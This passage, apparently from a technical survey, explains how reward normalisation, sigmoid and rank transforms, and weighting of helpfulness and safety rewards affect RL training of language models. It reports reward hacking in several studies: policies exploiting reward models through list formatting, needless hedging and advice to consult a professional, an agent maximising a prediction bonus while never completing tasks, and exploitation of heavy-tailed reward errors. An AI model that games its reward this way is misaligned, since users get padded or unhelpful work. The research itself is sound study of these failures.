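Dividing by the reward spread can give the best response in a near-tie the same advantage as a clear success. Suppose a reward model scores eight responses, and one gets 0.01 more than the other seven, which are tied. Its advantage after division is 2.47, the same as for a single correct answer among seven failures with rewards of 1 and 0. (This figure uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by n − 1. Dividing by n gives 2.65 in both cases.) If the scores are raw Bradley-Terry scores, a lead of 0.01 means that 50.25% of judges would prefer the better response.

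With right-or-wrong rewards, dividing by the spread can amplify differences only so much, because the smallest possible spread in a group of eight responses that includes both right and wrong answers is about two-thirds of the largest. Learned rewards have no such limit, and their scores rarely tie exactly, so even eight equally bad responses get full-size advantages. The same happens with returns in the control tasks in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, where starting states whose returns barely vary get as much weight as those where there is most to learn.

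Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, derive a lower bound on the resulting noise. They model each reward as a response's true average reward plus random noise with variance v_noise. Let v be the total reward variance for a prompt, including noise, and let G be the number of responses. After division by √v, the average squared error of the gradient estimate is at least

(1/G) · (v_noise / v) · E[ ‖∇log π‖² ].

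Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 on each of two prompts, and the true rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the first and 0.01 on the second. The noise share v_noise/v is then 1% on the first prompt and 96% on the second. With centring only, the corresponding lower bound is v_noise·E[‖∇log π‖²]/G, which is about the same for both prompts if their gradients of log π are similar in size. Dividing by the spread makes the bound 97 times larger on the second prompt than on the first.

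Dividing by the reward spread scales signal and noise equally within a prompt. The harm comes from combining prompts in a batch, because prompts whose reward differences are mostly noise then contribute as much to the update as prompts whose differences are useful. Sampling more responses per prompt averages out more of the noise, but division still gives uninformative prompts the same weight as informative ones.

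RAGEN-2 ranks prompts by reward variance before each update and keeps the highest-ranked ones until they account for a chosen share of the total variance. In a test on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, with a 3-billion-parameter model, keeping 90% of the variance raised the best success rate from 17% to 38% and prevented collapse. Keeping the prompts with the least variance gave a success rate of 29%, compared with 44% for those with the most. With a learned reward, though, high variance may also come from large errors, so filtering by variance cannot replace checking the reward model's accuracy.

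### Comparing group and batch scaling under noise

In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (October 2026) compared the two divisors on an unusually noisy reward. They trained models to answer Reddit users' requests for recommendations. The original method randomly picks one person who replied to the request and rewards a suggested title if that person had named it. This random choice accounted for 85% of the variance in the advantages on the main dataset.

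Averaging the reward over everyone who replied removes this noise but produces fractions. If one of 40 people named a title and only one of the eight sampled lists includes it, that list's reward is 1/40. Dividing by the reward spread within the group gives the list about the same advantage as if all 40 people had named the title. Li and colleagues prove that this division can amplify one person's vote by a factor as large as the number of people who replied, which is 40 here. For rewards of 0 or 1 in groups of 8, the divisor varies by at most a factor of 1.51.

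Division did better in the experiments than this proof might suggest. The table shows a 2-billion-parameter model's recall, which is the percentage of titles people had named that appeared among its 20 suggestions.

| Reward | Group-wise division | Batch-wide division |
|---|---|---|
| One randomly chosen person's titles | 20.97 | 20.43 |
| Average over everyone who replied | 22.53 | 21.95 |
| 1 if anyone named the title | 22.53 | 21.84 |

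Group-wise division did better even with the averaged reward. One run with this combination on a 3-billion-parameter model diverged, with its KL divergence rising from 0.6 to 47, but it lacked the length control the other runs had. Li and colleagues therefore describe the amplification as a worst case. For the randomly chosen person's titles, group-wise division led in six of ten comparisons across models and datasets and batch-wide division in four, mostly with one seed each. When the reward is 0 or 1, knowing that it is noisy is not enough to choose between the two methods.

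Hou also tested noise by randomly reversing the automatic checker's verdicts. If each verdict is reversed with probability q, the expected reward is (1 − 2q) times the true one, plus q. With q = 10%, the gain from training was 91% of the usual gain on one seed and 106% on the other. Hou attributes this to the standardisation, which cancels a change of scale and offset. But it does not cancel the noise completely, because reversed verdicts also add to the group's standard deviation. At q = 10%, the weight on ∇p falls from 2 to 1.6 when p = 0.5 and from 4.6 to 2.3 when p = 0.05. Adam can cancel the reduction common to both prompts, but the harder prompt (p = 0.05) still loses some of its extra weight.

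The spread can also depend on chance, and dividing by it can then change what the policy learns. Suppose a model forecasts an event whose true probability is 80%, and two sampled forecasts say 80% and 90%. The reward is minus the squared error. If the event happens, the 90% forecast scores 0.03 more than the 80% forecast. If it doesn't, the 90% forecast scores 0.17 less. On average, the 90% forecast scores lower, by 0.01 (0.8·0.03 − 0.2·0.17 = −0.01), so the undivided rewards favour the accurate forecast. After division by the spread within the pair, the higher-scoring forecast gets the same advantage whatever the size of the gap. The 90% forecast scores higher 80% of the time, so training favours overconfidence.

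*AlphaBet* (2026) found this effect in a model trained to forecast events. Standardising the rewards worsened its probabilities under both scoring rules tested and made its forecasts too extreme. The share of questions on which the model ranked the right outcome first did not change significantly. A batch-wide divisor should largely avoid the problem because one event's outcome barely affects it.

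### When every attempt fails, small coefficients cancel

Designers often add a small bonus to a rare success reward, using a small coefficient λ to keep the bonus secondary. If every attempt in a group fails, the success reward is the same for all of them. Let s_i be the bonus for attempt i before the coefficient. With no other reward differences, and if ε is negligible, the advantage is

λ·(s_i − s̄) / (λ·σ_s) = (s_i − s̄) / σ_s.

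When a bonus is the only reward that varies within a group, dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the bonus's coefficient. Suppose success is worth 10 and one failed attempt receives an extra 0.1. In a group of four with one success, the sample standard deviation is about 5, so the bonus raises that attempt's advantage by about 0.01. In a group where all four fail and only one gets the bonus, that attempt gets an advantage of 1.5.

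Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, studied this with agents doing household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based environment. The agent also predicted its next observation, and a program checked each prediction. The bonus at each step was λ times the change in prediction accuracy, so the total bonus over an episode was between −λ and λ, compared with a reward of 10 for success.

Wang tried coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 on a 4-billion-parameter model. All three runs collapsed to a success rate of 0% or 1%. The largest advantages in groups where every attempt failed were between about 7 and 9 and showed no trend as the coefficient increased. The policy ended up making perfect predictions and never completing a task. Further runs with λ = 0.1 tested the cause. The table gives average success rates late in training.

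| Bonus | Normalisation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No | Group-wise division | 49.5% |
| Yes | Group-wise division | 1.0% |
| Yes | Centring only | 51.6% |
| No | Centring only | 52.6% |
| Yes | Group-wise division, dropping groups where every attempt failed | 39.6% |

Removing the division restored the success rate to the baseline, although the bonus still gave no benefit. Dropping the failed groups also prevented collapse. In a larger final evaluation, that run scored 40.7%, equal to the weakest of the three baseline seeds, so it may not be worse than the baseline. Batch-wide standardisation with REINFORCE++ did not collapse either, and reached 48.4% with the bonus and 55.2% without it.

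The advantages were so large partly because Wang's code standardised the rewards of individual steps, pooling up to 200 from four attempts. Advantages can reach about 14 in a pool of 200, but only 1.5 when four episode totals are standardised. The cancellation follows from the formula in both cases, but the speed and severity of the collapse may differ with episode totals.

The study is also limited by having a single author, one seed for most of the diagnostic runs, and one model family, one agent framework and one kind of prediction bonus for all the main experiments. A penalty for invalid actions also contributed to the spread, but its share cannot be determined from the logs. In the study's favour, Wang registered predictions before the runs finished and repeated the collapse at three model sizes and in a simulated online shop. Normalising the success reward and the bonus separately is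 another possible response, but it has its own problems.

### Zero spread, the constant ε and floors

If all the rewards in a group are equal, every centred reward is zero, so all three methods give zero advantages. For right-or-wrong rewards, the probability of this in a group of G responses is

p^G + (1 − p)^G.

Bay and Yearick calculate that with 8 responses per prompt, 44% of groups on their mathematics dataset would have no reward spread. Hou's base model answered only 0.08% of questions correctly when the prompt contained no worked examples, so 99.4% of groups would contain only wrong answers and so have no spread. Three worked examples raised accuracy to 18.3%, and about 80% of groups then had mixed results.

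Groups whose responses all receive the same reward waste sampling and shrink the effective batch. At the points reported in Hou's standard runs, 112 to 184 of the 256 responses in a batch remained after such groups were removed. Thinking Machines' software can remove these groups, and DAPO samples replacements for them. If such a group is kept and the loss includes a separate KL penalty, the group still produces an update, but only towards the reference policy.

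Code usually adds a small constant ε to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. Li and colleagues' code uses 10⁻⁴ and Wang's uses 10⁻⁶. These values prevent numerical errors but do little to limit the effect of noise. Setting a floor, which means dividing by the larger of σ(x) and a chosen minimum, limits it more. The table shows the best response's advantage when the other seven responses are tied below it.

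| Lead over the others | ε = 10⁻⁶ | ε = 10⁻⁴ | Floor of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.47 | 2.47 | 2.47 |
| 0.01 | 2.47 | 2.41 | 0.09 |
| 0.001 | 2.47 | 1.93 | 0.009 |
| 0.0001 | 2.41 | 0.65 | 0.0009 |

Above the floor, the method works like GRPO. Below it, every prompt has the same divisor, so small differences stay small. A floor of 0.1 never affects right-or-wrong rewards in groups of 8, because their standard deviation is either zero or at least 0.33. Sullivan and colleagues' threshold on the percentile gap is a similar safeguard.

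Both ε and the floor are in units of reward, so they have to change with the reward model's scale. A sensible floor is the size of the reward model's noise. To estimate this noise, an engineer can train two reward models with different random seeds, put them on the same scale and score the same responses with both. They can then subtract each model's mean score for each prompt, take the standard deviation of the difference between the two models' scores, and divide it by √2 to estimate the noise in one model. This estimate misses errors that the two models share.

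### Choosing a divisor

For a learned reward, the safest default is to divide all rewards by a single within-prompt spread, measured on a reference set before training, and then only centre them during training. This preserves the differences in spread between prompts and keeps the KL coefficient at β, instead of β·σ(x), in units of the rescaled reward. The table also gives starting points for other cases.

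| Reward | Conditions | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | Reliable checker, up to 16 responses | Centring only or group-wise division; expect a small difference |
| Right or wrong | Many wrong answers pass, and groups are large | Centring only or batch-wide division |
| Learned score | Noise unknown, or few responses per prompt | Centring with one fixed scale |
| Learned score | Scale differs between subjects, noise is low, at least 8 responses | Group-wise division with a floor |
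| Rare success plus a small bonus | Many groups where every attempt fails | Centring only or batch-wide division |
| Forecasts scored against one outcome | Any group size | Centring only or batch-wide division |

The second row is there because division gives rare verdicts more weight in larger groups. If the policy never solves a problem but the checker passes 10% of its wrong answers, more than half of all groups of 8 will contain a false success. After division, a lone false success has an advantage of about 2.6 in a group of 8 and about 7.9 in a group of 64. The last row applies to any reward where one chance event affects the whole group's scores.

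A short trial with the same prompts, seeds and total number of responses can test the choice. Since the multipliers also change the size of the update, each method needs its own learning rate. The log should include:

- The 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of σ(x), in units of the original reward.
- The share of groups with no spread, counting groups where all attempts succeed separately from those where all fail.
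- The share of groups whose spread is below the estimated noise.
- The share of the total absolute advantage that comes from the quarter of groups with the smallest non-zero spread.
- The largest absolute advantage in each batch.
- The spread of each part of the reward in groups where every attempt fails, so that a small bonus cannot take over the update unnoticed.

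## Bounding or bending the reward instead of rescaling it

Changing a reward's scale or offset keeps the gaps between scores in proportion. A non-linear transformation, such as a sigmoid, shrinks some gaps more than others. If it is monotone, meaning that a higher score always stays higher, it preserves the ranking of individual responses but can still change the ranking of policies, because training maximises average reward.

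Suppose one policy always gives a response that scores 2, while another gives responses that score 0 or 5 with equal probability. The averages are 2 and 2.5, so the second policy is better, and it stays better under any positive scale and any offset. A sigmoid turns the scores 0, 2 and 5 into 0.50, 0.88 and 0.99. The averages become 0.88 and 0.75, so the first policy is now better.

The transformation matters when the policy has to trade one gain against another. Under a KL penalty, for instance, the best policy multiplies the reference policy's probabilities by exp(u/β), where u is the transformed reward, so changing the gaps between rewards changes the odds of one response over another. If the policy could pick the top-scoring response to every prompt without a penalty, the transformation wouldn't matter, because the top response stays the same.

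### The log-sigmoid of a centred reward

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived a transformation from a definition of what training should achieve. Let G be the event that a response is good. The goal is a policy that samples from the reference policy's responses, given that they are good. By Bayes' rule, its probabilities are proportional to

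π_ref(y | x) · P(G | x, y).

Raising P(G | x, y) to the power 1/β makes the selection stricter or looser. The result matches the best policy under a KL penalty when u = log P(G | x, y).

The remaining step is to define "good". Wang and colleagues count a response as good if a judge would prefer it to a reference response to the same prompt. The Bradley-Terry model gives this event a probability of σ(r − r_ref), so the reward to use is

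u(x, y) = log σ( r(x, y) − r_ref(x) ).

At β = 1, the best policy works like sampling responses from the reference policy and keeping only those a judge prefers to the reference response. At β = 0.05, a response is kept only if it wins 20 independent comparisons in a row.

The table shows how the transformation treats equal steps in the raw score.

| Centred score | Chance of beating the reference response | Transformed reward | Raw gain over the row above | Transformed gain |
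|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | −2.13 | | |
| 0 | 50% | −0.69 | 2 | 1.43 |
| 2 | 88% | −0.13 | 2 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 98% | −0.02 | 2 | 0.11 |

The transformed reward rises almost as fast as the raw reward when the score is well below the reference, but barely rises when the score is well above it. Training therefore concentrates on responses that are still poor.

Wang and colleagues give the example of two responses that beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. At β = 1, training multiplies the odds of the second response relative to the first by 10 with raw scores and by 1.01 with the transformed reward. At β = 0.05, the factors are about 10²⁰ and 1.2. A learned reward can hardly be accurate enough to justify a factor of 10²⁰.

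The researchers tested this on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They trained a 220-million-parameter reward model for each quality and used PPO with a range of KL coefficients. For helpfulness, the reference score was the estimated 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on the same prompt. For harmlessness, it was the score of a stock reply such as "I can't answer that".

At every level of KL divergence, policies trained on the transformed reward beat the starting model more often than policies trained on the raw reward. This held whether the judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data or a prompted language model. The transformed reward also led to fewer very low and very high scores, and to less use of two tricks that the reward models scored highly, formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional.

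Neither step of the transformation helped on its own. Centring alone changed nothing, as expected for a per-prompt offset. Applying the log-sigmoid to uncentred rewards did worse than using the raw reward, because the curve then flattens at an arbitrary level of quality for each prompt.

### What a sum of transformed rewards means

Suppose a response should be both helpful and harmless, and let P₁ and P₂ be its chances of beating the reference response on each. If the two judgements are independent, the chance that it is good in both respects is P₁·P₂, and

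log(P₁·P₂) = log P₁ + log P₂.

Adding the transformed rewards therefore gives the log of the chance that the response is good in every respect.

The independence assumption applies to judgements of a given response. Helpful responses may well be more harmful on average, as long as knowing the verdict on one quality of a given response doesn't help predict the verdict on the other. Differences between judges can break this assumption. Suppose half the judges are strict and approve of each quality independently with probability 0.5, and the other half are lenient and do so with probability 0.9. Each quality has an approval rate of 70%, and the product of the two rates is 49%, but 53% of judges approve of both.

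Summing raw scores lets a high score on one quality offset a low score on another. Wang and colleagues compare a response that beats the reference 90% of the time on each of two qualities with one that does so 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. The raw scores of the two responses have exactly the same sum. Their chances of beating the reference on both qualities are 81% and 45% respectively, so at β = 1 the transformed sum favours the balanced response by a factor of 1.8.

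In the experiments with both rewards, a response counted as a win if it scored above the starting model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The transformed sum did better than the best weighted average of raw scores, both with PPO and when picking the best of up to 191 samples. Bending a single reward can't change which sample is best, so the improvement in picking samples must come from the way the rewards combine. The test suits the method because a large gain on one quality can't make up for a low score on the other. Someone who would accept that trade might prefer the weighted average.

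### Preference As Reward

The log-sigmoid has an upper limit but no lower one, so a centred score of −10 still gives a reward of about −10. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, argue that a reward should be bounded, and that it should rise quickly at first and then level off gradually. Their method, Preference As Reward (PAR), drops the logarithm and averages over M reference responses:

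u(x, y) = (1/M) · Σ_m σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref,m) ).

The reference responses come from the starting model, so u is the reward model's estimate of how often the new response would beat them. At the start of training, most centred scores are near zero, where the sigmoid is steepest.

The main experiment used PPO to train Gemma2-2B on about 33,000 prompts, with β = 0.005 and a reward model that was about 70% accurate. The table shows results after one pass through the data, with length-adjusted win rates against the starting model. WARM averages the weights of five reward models.

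| Reward | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | MT-Bench score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Raw | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Standardised | 0.03% | 1.51 |
| Clipped | 0% | 1.26 |
| Log-sigmoid-centred | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| WARM | 60.7% | 4.73 |
| Min-max scaled | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

A win rate near zero means the policy had collapsed by the end of training, but it may have been much better earlier. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little to improve the best checkpoint of a run. It mainly keeps quality high for longer, so the choice of when to stop matters less.

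Some of that benefit may come from scale. The sigmoid's slope is at most 0.25, so the same β is at least four times as strong relative to the reward as it is with raw scores. At a centred score of 4, it is 57 times as strong. Min-max scaling, which maps the lowest score to 0 and the highest to 1, came close to PAR, although it changes only the scale and offset as long as those two scores stay the same. The sigmoid's shape seems to matter more in longer training. In a second pass through the data, win rates fell with min-max scaling and WARM but stayed high with PAR.

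Fu and colleagues also compared PAR with the raw reward on four base models, using Anthropic's helpfulness data:

- With PPO, the raw reward led to a collapse on Gemma2-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and to a gradual decline on Gemma2-2B. PAR prevented all three. Qwen3-4B was stable with either reward.
- With advantage actor-critic (A2C), a simpler relative of PPO, the win rate on Gemma2-2B ended at 40% with the raw reward and about 74% with PAR.
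- With GRPO, whose division by the group's spread partly undoes a bound, the differences were smaller. On Llama, the win rate fell to 52% with the raw reward and 62% with PAR. On Qwen, the raw reward finished slightly ahead, at 84% against 81%.

DPO reached about 74% on the same Llama model, well above both GRPO runs. A language model judged the responses in these tests. Two of the researchers also judged a sample of 200 PAR comparisons. In their judgement, the policy's win rates were 70.0% and 71.5%, close to the language model's figure of 68.5%.

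The collapses were worst in algorithms that train a value network, which fits the earlier finding that value errors grow with the reward. Fu and colleagues offer a limit on the variance of returns as an explanation, but that limit is 1/(1 − γ)², which is a million at γ = 0.999. The limit on the variance of the reward itself is simpler and more informative, since a reward between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 0.25.

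### The centre and the scale matter more

Once the reward passes through a nonlinear function such as a sigmoid, a per-prompt offset affects the best policy, and adjusting β can no longer compensate for a change of scale. The table shows the gap between the PAR rewards of two responses with raw scores of 5 and 6, using one reference response. In the first and last columns, all three scores, including the reference's, are multiplied by a common factor before the sigmoid.

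| Reference score | Scores × 0.1 | Scores unchanged | Scores × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 0.025 | 0.245 | 0.987 |
| 3 | 0.025 | 0.072 | 0.000000002 |
| 0 | 0.023 | 0.004 | 0 (to 20 decimal places) |

The reference score determines which responses fall on the steep part of the curve, and the scale determines how wide that part is. When the scores are very small, the sigmoid is almost a straight line, so the bounded reward behaves like an ordinary one. When the scores are very large, the sigmoid becomes a step function, and only responses on opposite sides of the reference score get different rewards.

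Training a reward model on the judgements of more careful annotators produces larger scores, so the sigmoid saturates sooner. Standardising the scores first makes the curve more predictable, but σ(r − r_ref) is then no longer the probability that a judge prefers the response. To keep that meaning, an engineer should centre the scores without dividing them, and check the predicted probabilities against held-out comparisons.

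Fu and colleagues made a similar check during training and found that the reward model's predicted win rates roughly matched an outside judge's up to about 0.8, then became unreliable. At 0.8, the sigmoid still has 64% of its maximum slope, so PAR weakens the incentive to go above that point but does not remove it. In their tests, a single reference response was enough to centre the scores, while a sigmoid with no reference did much worse.

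Saturation also affects bad responses. At a centred score of −6, the sigmoid's slope is 1% of its maximum, so PAR gives a policy little extra reward for improving on prompts where it does very badly. The log-sigmoid keeps almost its full slope there. When every response to a prompt is on the flat upper part of the curve, the reward differences almost vanish and the KL penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference. This can limit overoptimisation, but it can also stop learning too early if the reference score is too low.

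### Clips, tanh, steps and ranks

Hard clipping leaves scores between two limits unchanged and sets any score beyond a limit to that limit. With limits of −2 and 2, centred scores of 3 and 7 both become 2. Gaps between scores inside the limits stay the same size, so β has the same effect there, but the policy can't learn from differences between scores beyond the same limit.

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, bends the reward gradually. It is a rescaled and shifted sigmoid, tanh(z) = 2σ(2z) − 1, so applying it to a centred score is the same as doubling the score, applying the sigmoid, and stretching the result to run from −1 to 1. At a centred score of 2, tanh has 7% of its maximum slope, compared with 42% for the sigmoid. Any difference in results between the two comes from the scale and can be removed by rescaling.

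Clipping only extreme values can help even where full saturation does not. *LongR* (2026) trains models to reason over long documents using a reward that can't exceed 1 but has no lower limit. Clipping it at −1 raised the overall benchmark score from 36.23 to 36.98, with small gains in all five subsets. The reward comes from a language model's probabilities, not human preferences, so the result is weak evidence of how often reward models need clipping.

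*Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) replaces the curve with steps, so that responses with similar scores get the same reward. In one demonstration, the reward combined a correct score for following instructions with a spurious bonus for hedging. Training directly on this reward produced excessive hedging, which the stepped version reduced. The method modestly reduces the reward model's ability to distinguish good responses from bad ones, because it removes small real differences along with false ones.

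Using ranks removes the dependence on scale and offset entirely. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) replaces a response's score with the share of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt that it beats, counting ties as half. This reward lies between 0 and 1, and no strictly increasing transformation of the scores changes it. PAR approaches the same reward as the scale of the scores grows without limit. However, beating a response by a small margin counts as much as beating it by a large one. The estimate is also rough, since with 100 reference responses per prompt, as in the paper's experiments, the error is only guaranteed to be at most 0.14 with 95% probability.

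Increasing returns suit the policy better than diminishing returns when users will see the best of several responses, because the policy should then sometimes take risks. For the best of four, Balashankar and colleagues found that exp(10u), where u is the rank-based reward, was close to optimal. For the worst of four, which represents an attacker who keeps trying until the model produces something harmful, −exp(−10u) worked well. In experiments with PPO, exponential transformations improved on the best earlier methods by up to 3 percentage points for helpfulness, 8 for summarisation and 5 for harmlessness, each measured under the matching selection rule.

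### Heavy-tailed errors

A KL penalty can fail completely if a reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved this for heavy-tailed rewards, where the chance of a score above t falls more slowly than e^(−at) for every a > 0.

Suppose a policy raises the share of its responses that score above t to 1/t and otherwise matches the reference policy. This adds at least about 1 to the average reward. The table shows the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy and its Rényi divergence of order 2, which is the logarithm of the average of π/π_ref over the policy's own responses.

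| Reference policy's chance of a score above t | t | KL divergence | Rényi divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/t³ (heavy tail) | 100 | 0.08 | 4.6 |
| 1/t³ (heavy tail) | 10,000 | 0.002 | 9.2 |
| e^(−t) (light tail) | 100 | 0.94 | 91 |
| e^(−t) (light tail) | 10,000 | 1.00 | 9,982 |

With the heavy tail, the KL divergence falls towards zero while the gain in reward remains. A policy can therefore reach any average reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy. The closed-form best policy doesn't exist, because its normalising sum Z(x) is infinite for every β. If the high scores are errors, true quality barely changes, since nearly all the responses still come from the reference policy.

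A bounded reward rules this out. For rewards between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the gain in average reward to √(KL/2), so a divergence of 0.002 nats can add at most about 0.03. The bound has to apply to each response's score, because if only the average reward is put through a sigmoid, a few enormous errors can still raise the sigmoid's output close to its maximum.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and found that their scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model scored very highly. Producing the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would raise the average reward by about 0.02 and add 13 nats of KL divergence.

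Kwa and colleagues also proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty leads to ever higher quality. Gao and colleagues' policies got worse instead, and Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors in those reward models depended on quality. The usual reason to bound a reward is therefore that high scores are unreliable, rather than that enormous scores are common. Fu and colleagues' comparison with an outside judge is an example of such unreliability.

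In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) created heavy tails artificially by raising the size of each score to a power κ and keeping its sign. At κ = 8, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 0.5 becomes 0.004, but the ranking stays the same. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO and scored the results with a stronger reward model. With the KL penalty and κ of 6 or more, the stronger model's scores rose and then collapsed. Replacing the KL penalty with a Rényi penalty, which discourages making rare responses common much more strongly, largely prevented the collapse without bounding the reward. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations in 2026 still use KL.

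When extreme rewards reflect real outcomes, bounding them removes differences that matter. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades stocks, where profits and losses are heavy-tailed. If its reward is clipped, a loss that bankrupts the firm counts no more than any other loss beyond the limit.

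## Putting several learned rewards on a common scale and weighting them

Developers often train one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, then train the policy on a weighted sum of the two scores. Suppose scores for the same prompt have a standard deviation of 2 for helpfulness and 0.25 for safety, and each has a weight of 1. A typical difference in helpfulness then changes the sum eight times as much as a typical difference in safety. If the two scores are independent and normally distributed, the sum ranks a random pair of responses in the same order as the helpfulness score 96% of the time, but in the same order as the safety score only 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

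A reward's effective weight in a sum is its assigned weight multiplied by its spread across responses to the same prompt. *FlowTTS-GRPO* (2026), which trains a text-to-speech model, tested this by not dividing each reward by its standard deviation. Audio quality, the reward with the larger spread, improved quickly, while speaker similarity improved slowly. *Two is better than one* (2026) trains language models using a model's confidence in its answer and how well that answer agrees with its other attempts. When the researchers added the two signals on their original scales, confidence outweighed agreement in the gradient by about a factor of ten, and accuracy suffered.

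### From spreads to weights

The engineer samples several responses to each prompt, scores all of them with every reward model, and computes each model's within-prompt spread s_k. The combined reward is

R = Σ_k w_k · r_k / s_k,

where the weights w_k express how much each quality should count. All the models have to score the same samples. If the safety spread came from a collection of deliberately varied attacks and the helpfulness spread from ordinary chats, the divisors would partly measure the difference between the datasets.

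*Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) follows a similar procedure. It measures each reward's standard deviation, s, on about 5% of the training set, weights each reward by 1/s, doubles the weight of the reward for staying on topic, and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. The table applies these steps to the earlier example, with safety as the doubled reward.

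| | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Within-prompt spread | 2 | 0.25 |
| 1 / spread | 0.5 | 4 |
| After doubling safety | 0.5 | 8 |
| Written weight | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| Effective weight | 0.12 | 0.24 |

Safety has only twice the effective weight of helpfulness, even though it has almost all of the written weight. The combined reward has a spread of about 0.26, compared with 2.02 for the original sum, so the old KL coefficient would be nearly eight times too strong.

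Standardising only some of the rewards leaves their relative influence uncertain. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) standardises two bonuses over each batch, multiplies them by 0.1, and adds them to a main reward that keeps its own scale. Each bonus then has a standard deviation of 0.1, so its influence is minor if the main reward's standard deviation is 0.5, but equal to the main reward's if that is also 0.1.

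Published weight ratios are hard to transfer from one set of rewards to another. *SAVeR²* (2026) compared several ratios for three parts of a safety reward. A 1:1:1 ratio gave the best safety scores on two benchmarks, while ratios such as 1:4:1 and 1:1:4 made training unstable. The same ratio would give a different balance on rewards with other spreads.

The last step is to check the trade-offs on real pairs of responses. With equal weights after standardisation, a safety gap of 0.25 cancels a helpfulness gap of 2. If both gaps are differences in raw Bradley-Terry scores, a 56% majority on safety cancels an 88% majority on helpfulness. The designer may want this, or it may give too much weight to a slight safety preference. The engineer can check by collecting pairs where one response is safer, the other is more helpful, and the combined scores are nearly equal. If people who read both responses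 usually choose the safer one, the safety weight is too low.

### Four possible units

| Unit | What one unit means | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | A typical difference between sampled responses | Typical differences in each quality matter equally |
| Range | The gap between the best and worst sampled responses | The extremes matter equally |
| Log-odds of preference | A gap at which 73% of judges prefer the better response | Equal majorities matter equally, and judges are equally consistent about each quality |
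| Elicited exchange rate | An amount of one quality that people accept for a stated amount of another | People apply a roughly constant rate, and the designer accepts it |

The range depends only on the highest and lowest scores. For a thousand normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1, it is about 6.5. Changing one score to −30 raises the range to about 33, so dividing by it makes the gaps between the other scores about five times smaller than before. The standard deviation rises only to 1.38. *Inference-Time Scaling for Joint Audio-Video Generation* (2026) criticises range scaling as sensitive to outliers. It also points out that ranks discard the size of differences, and that standard deviations measured in advance may not suit new data.

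*OneTrans-GSR* (2026), a system that arranges lists of recommendations, uses each objective's range within a group of candidate lists to scale it from 0 to 1, then combines the objectives with a weighted geometric mean. This mean lets a high score make up less for a low one than an ordinary average does. With equal weights, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have an average of 0.5 but a geometric mean of 0.3. A small minimum score prevents a single zero from making the whole reward zero. Moving an objective's zero point, which here is the lowest score in the group, can change how a geometric mean ranks the lists, but not how a weighted sum ranks them.

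Raw Bradley-Terry scores are already in log-odds, so they need no rescaling to share a unit. Wang and colleagues rely on this shared unit when they add log-sigmoid rewards. But scores also grow with the annotators' consistency, so if annotators find safety harder to judge than helpfulness, safety gets less weight for that reason alone.

To measure an exchange rate, the engineer shows people pairs in which one response leads on helpfulness by Δh and the other leads on safety by Δs, and asks which is better overall. The answers can then be fitted with

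P(the more helpful response wins) = σ( w_h·Δh − w_s·Δs ).

If people split evenly when Δh is 1 and Δs is 0.2, then w_s is five times w_h. This ratio doesn't depend on how common each kind of prompt is, as long as people make the same trade-off on all of them. But someone who accepts a slightly ruder answer for a clearer one may refuse any such trade when the topic is explosives.

A single reward model trained on overall preferences implicitly learns how to weight different objectives against each other. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) studies people who have different tastes but share a dislike of unsafe behaviour. If a personal reward is at most m in absolute value at each of L steps, taste can favour one trajectory over another by at most 2Lm. A safety penalty above that amount makes everyone prefer the safe trajectory to the unsafe one. The learned reward can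 therefore capture the shared safety preference, but its weight against a new task's reward still needs careful tuning, and it may carry over some of the original users' tastes.

### The case for giving each reward an equal say

Moral philosophers face a similar problem when they are unsure which ethical theory is correct. One proposal is to choose the option with the highest expected value, weighting each theory by its probability, but the theories do not share a unit of value. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) look for a unit that gives equally probable theories equal influence, and argue for scaling each theory's values to have the same variance.

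Their first argument for dividing by the standard deviation is geometric. Suppose one theory values two options at −4 and 1, and another values them at 3 and 4. Each theory's pair of values is a point on a graph. A theory that values both options equally lies on the diagonal and has no influence on the choice, so distance from the diagonal measures a theory's influence. The first theory is five times as far from the diagonal as the second. For n options, this distance is √n times the standard deviation of the theory's values, so dividing each theory's values by their standard deviation makes the distances equal.

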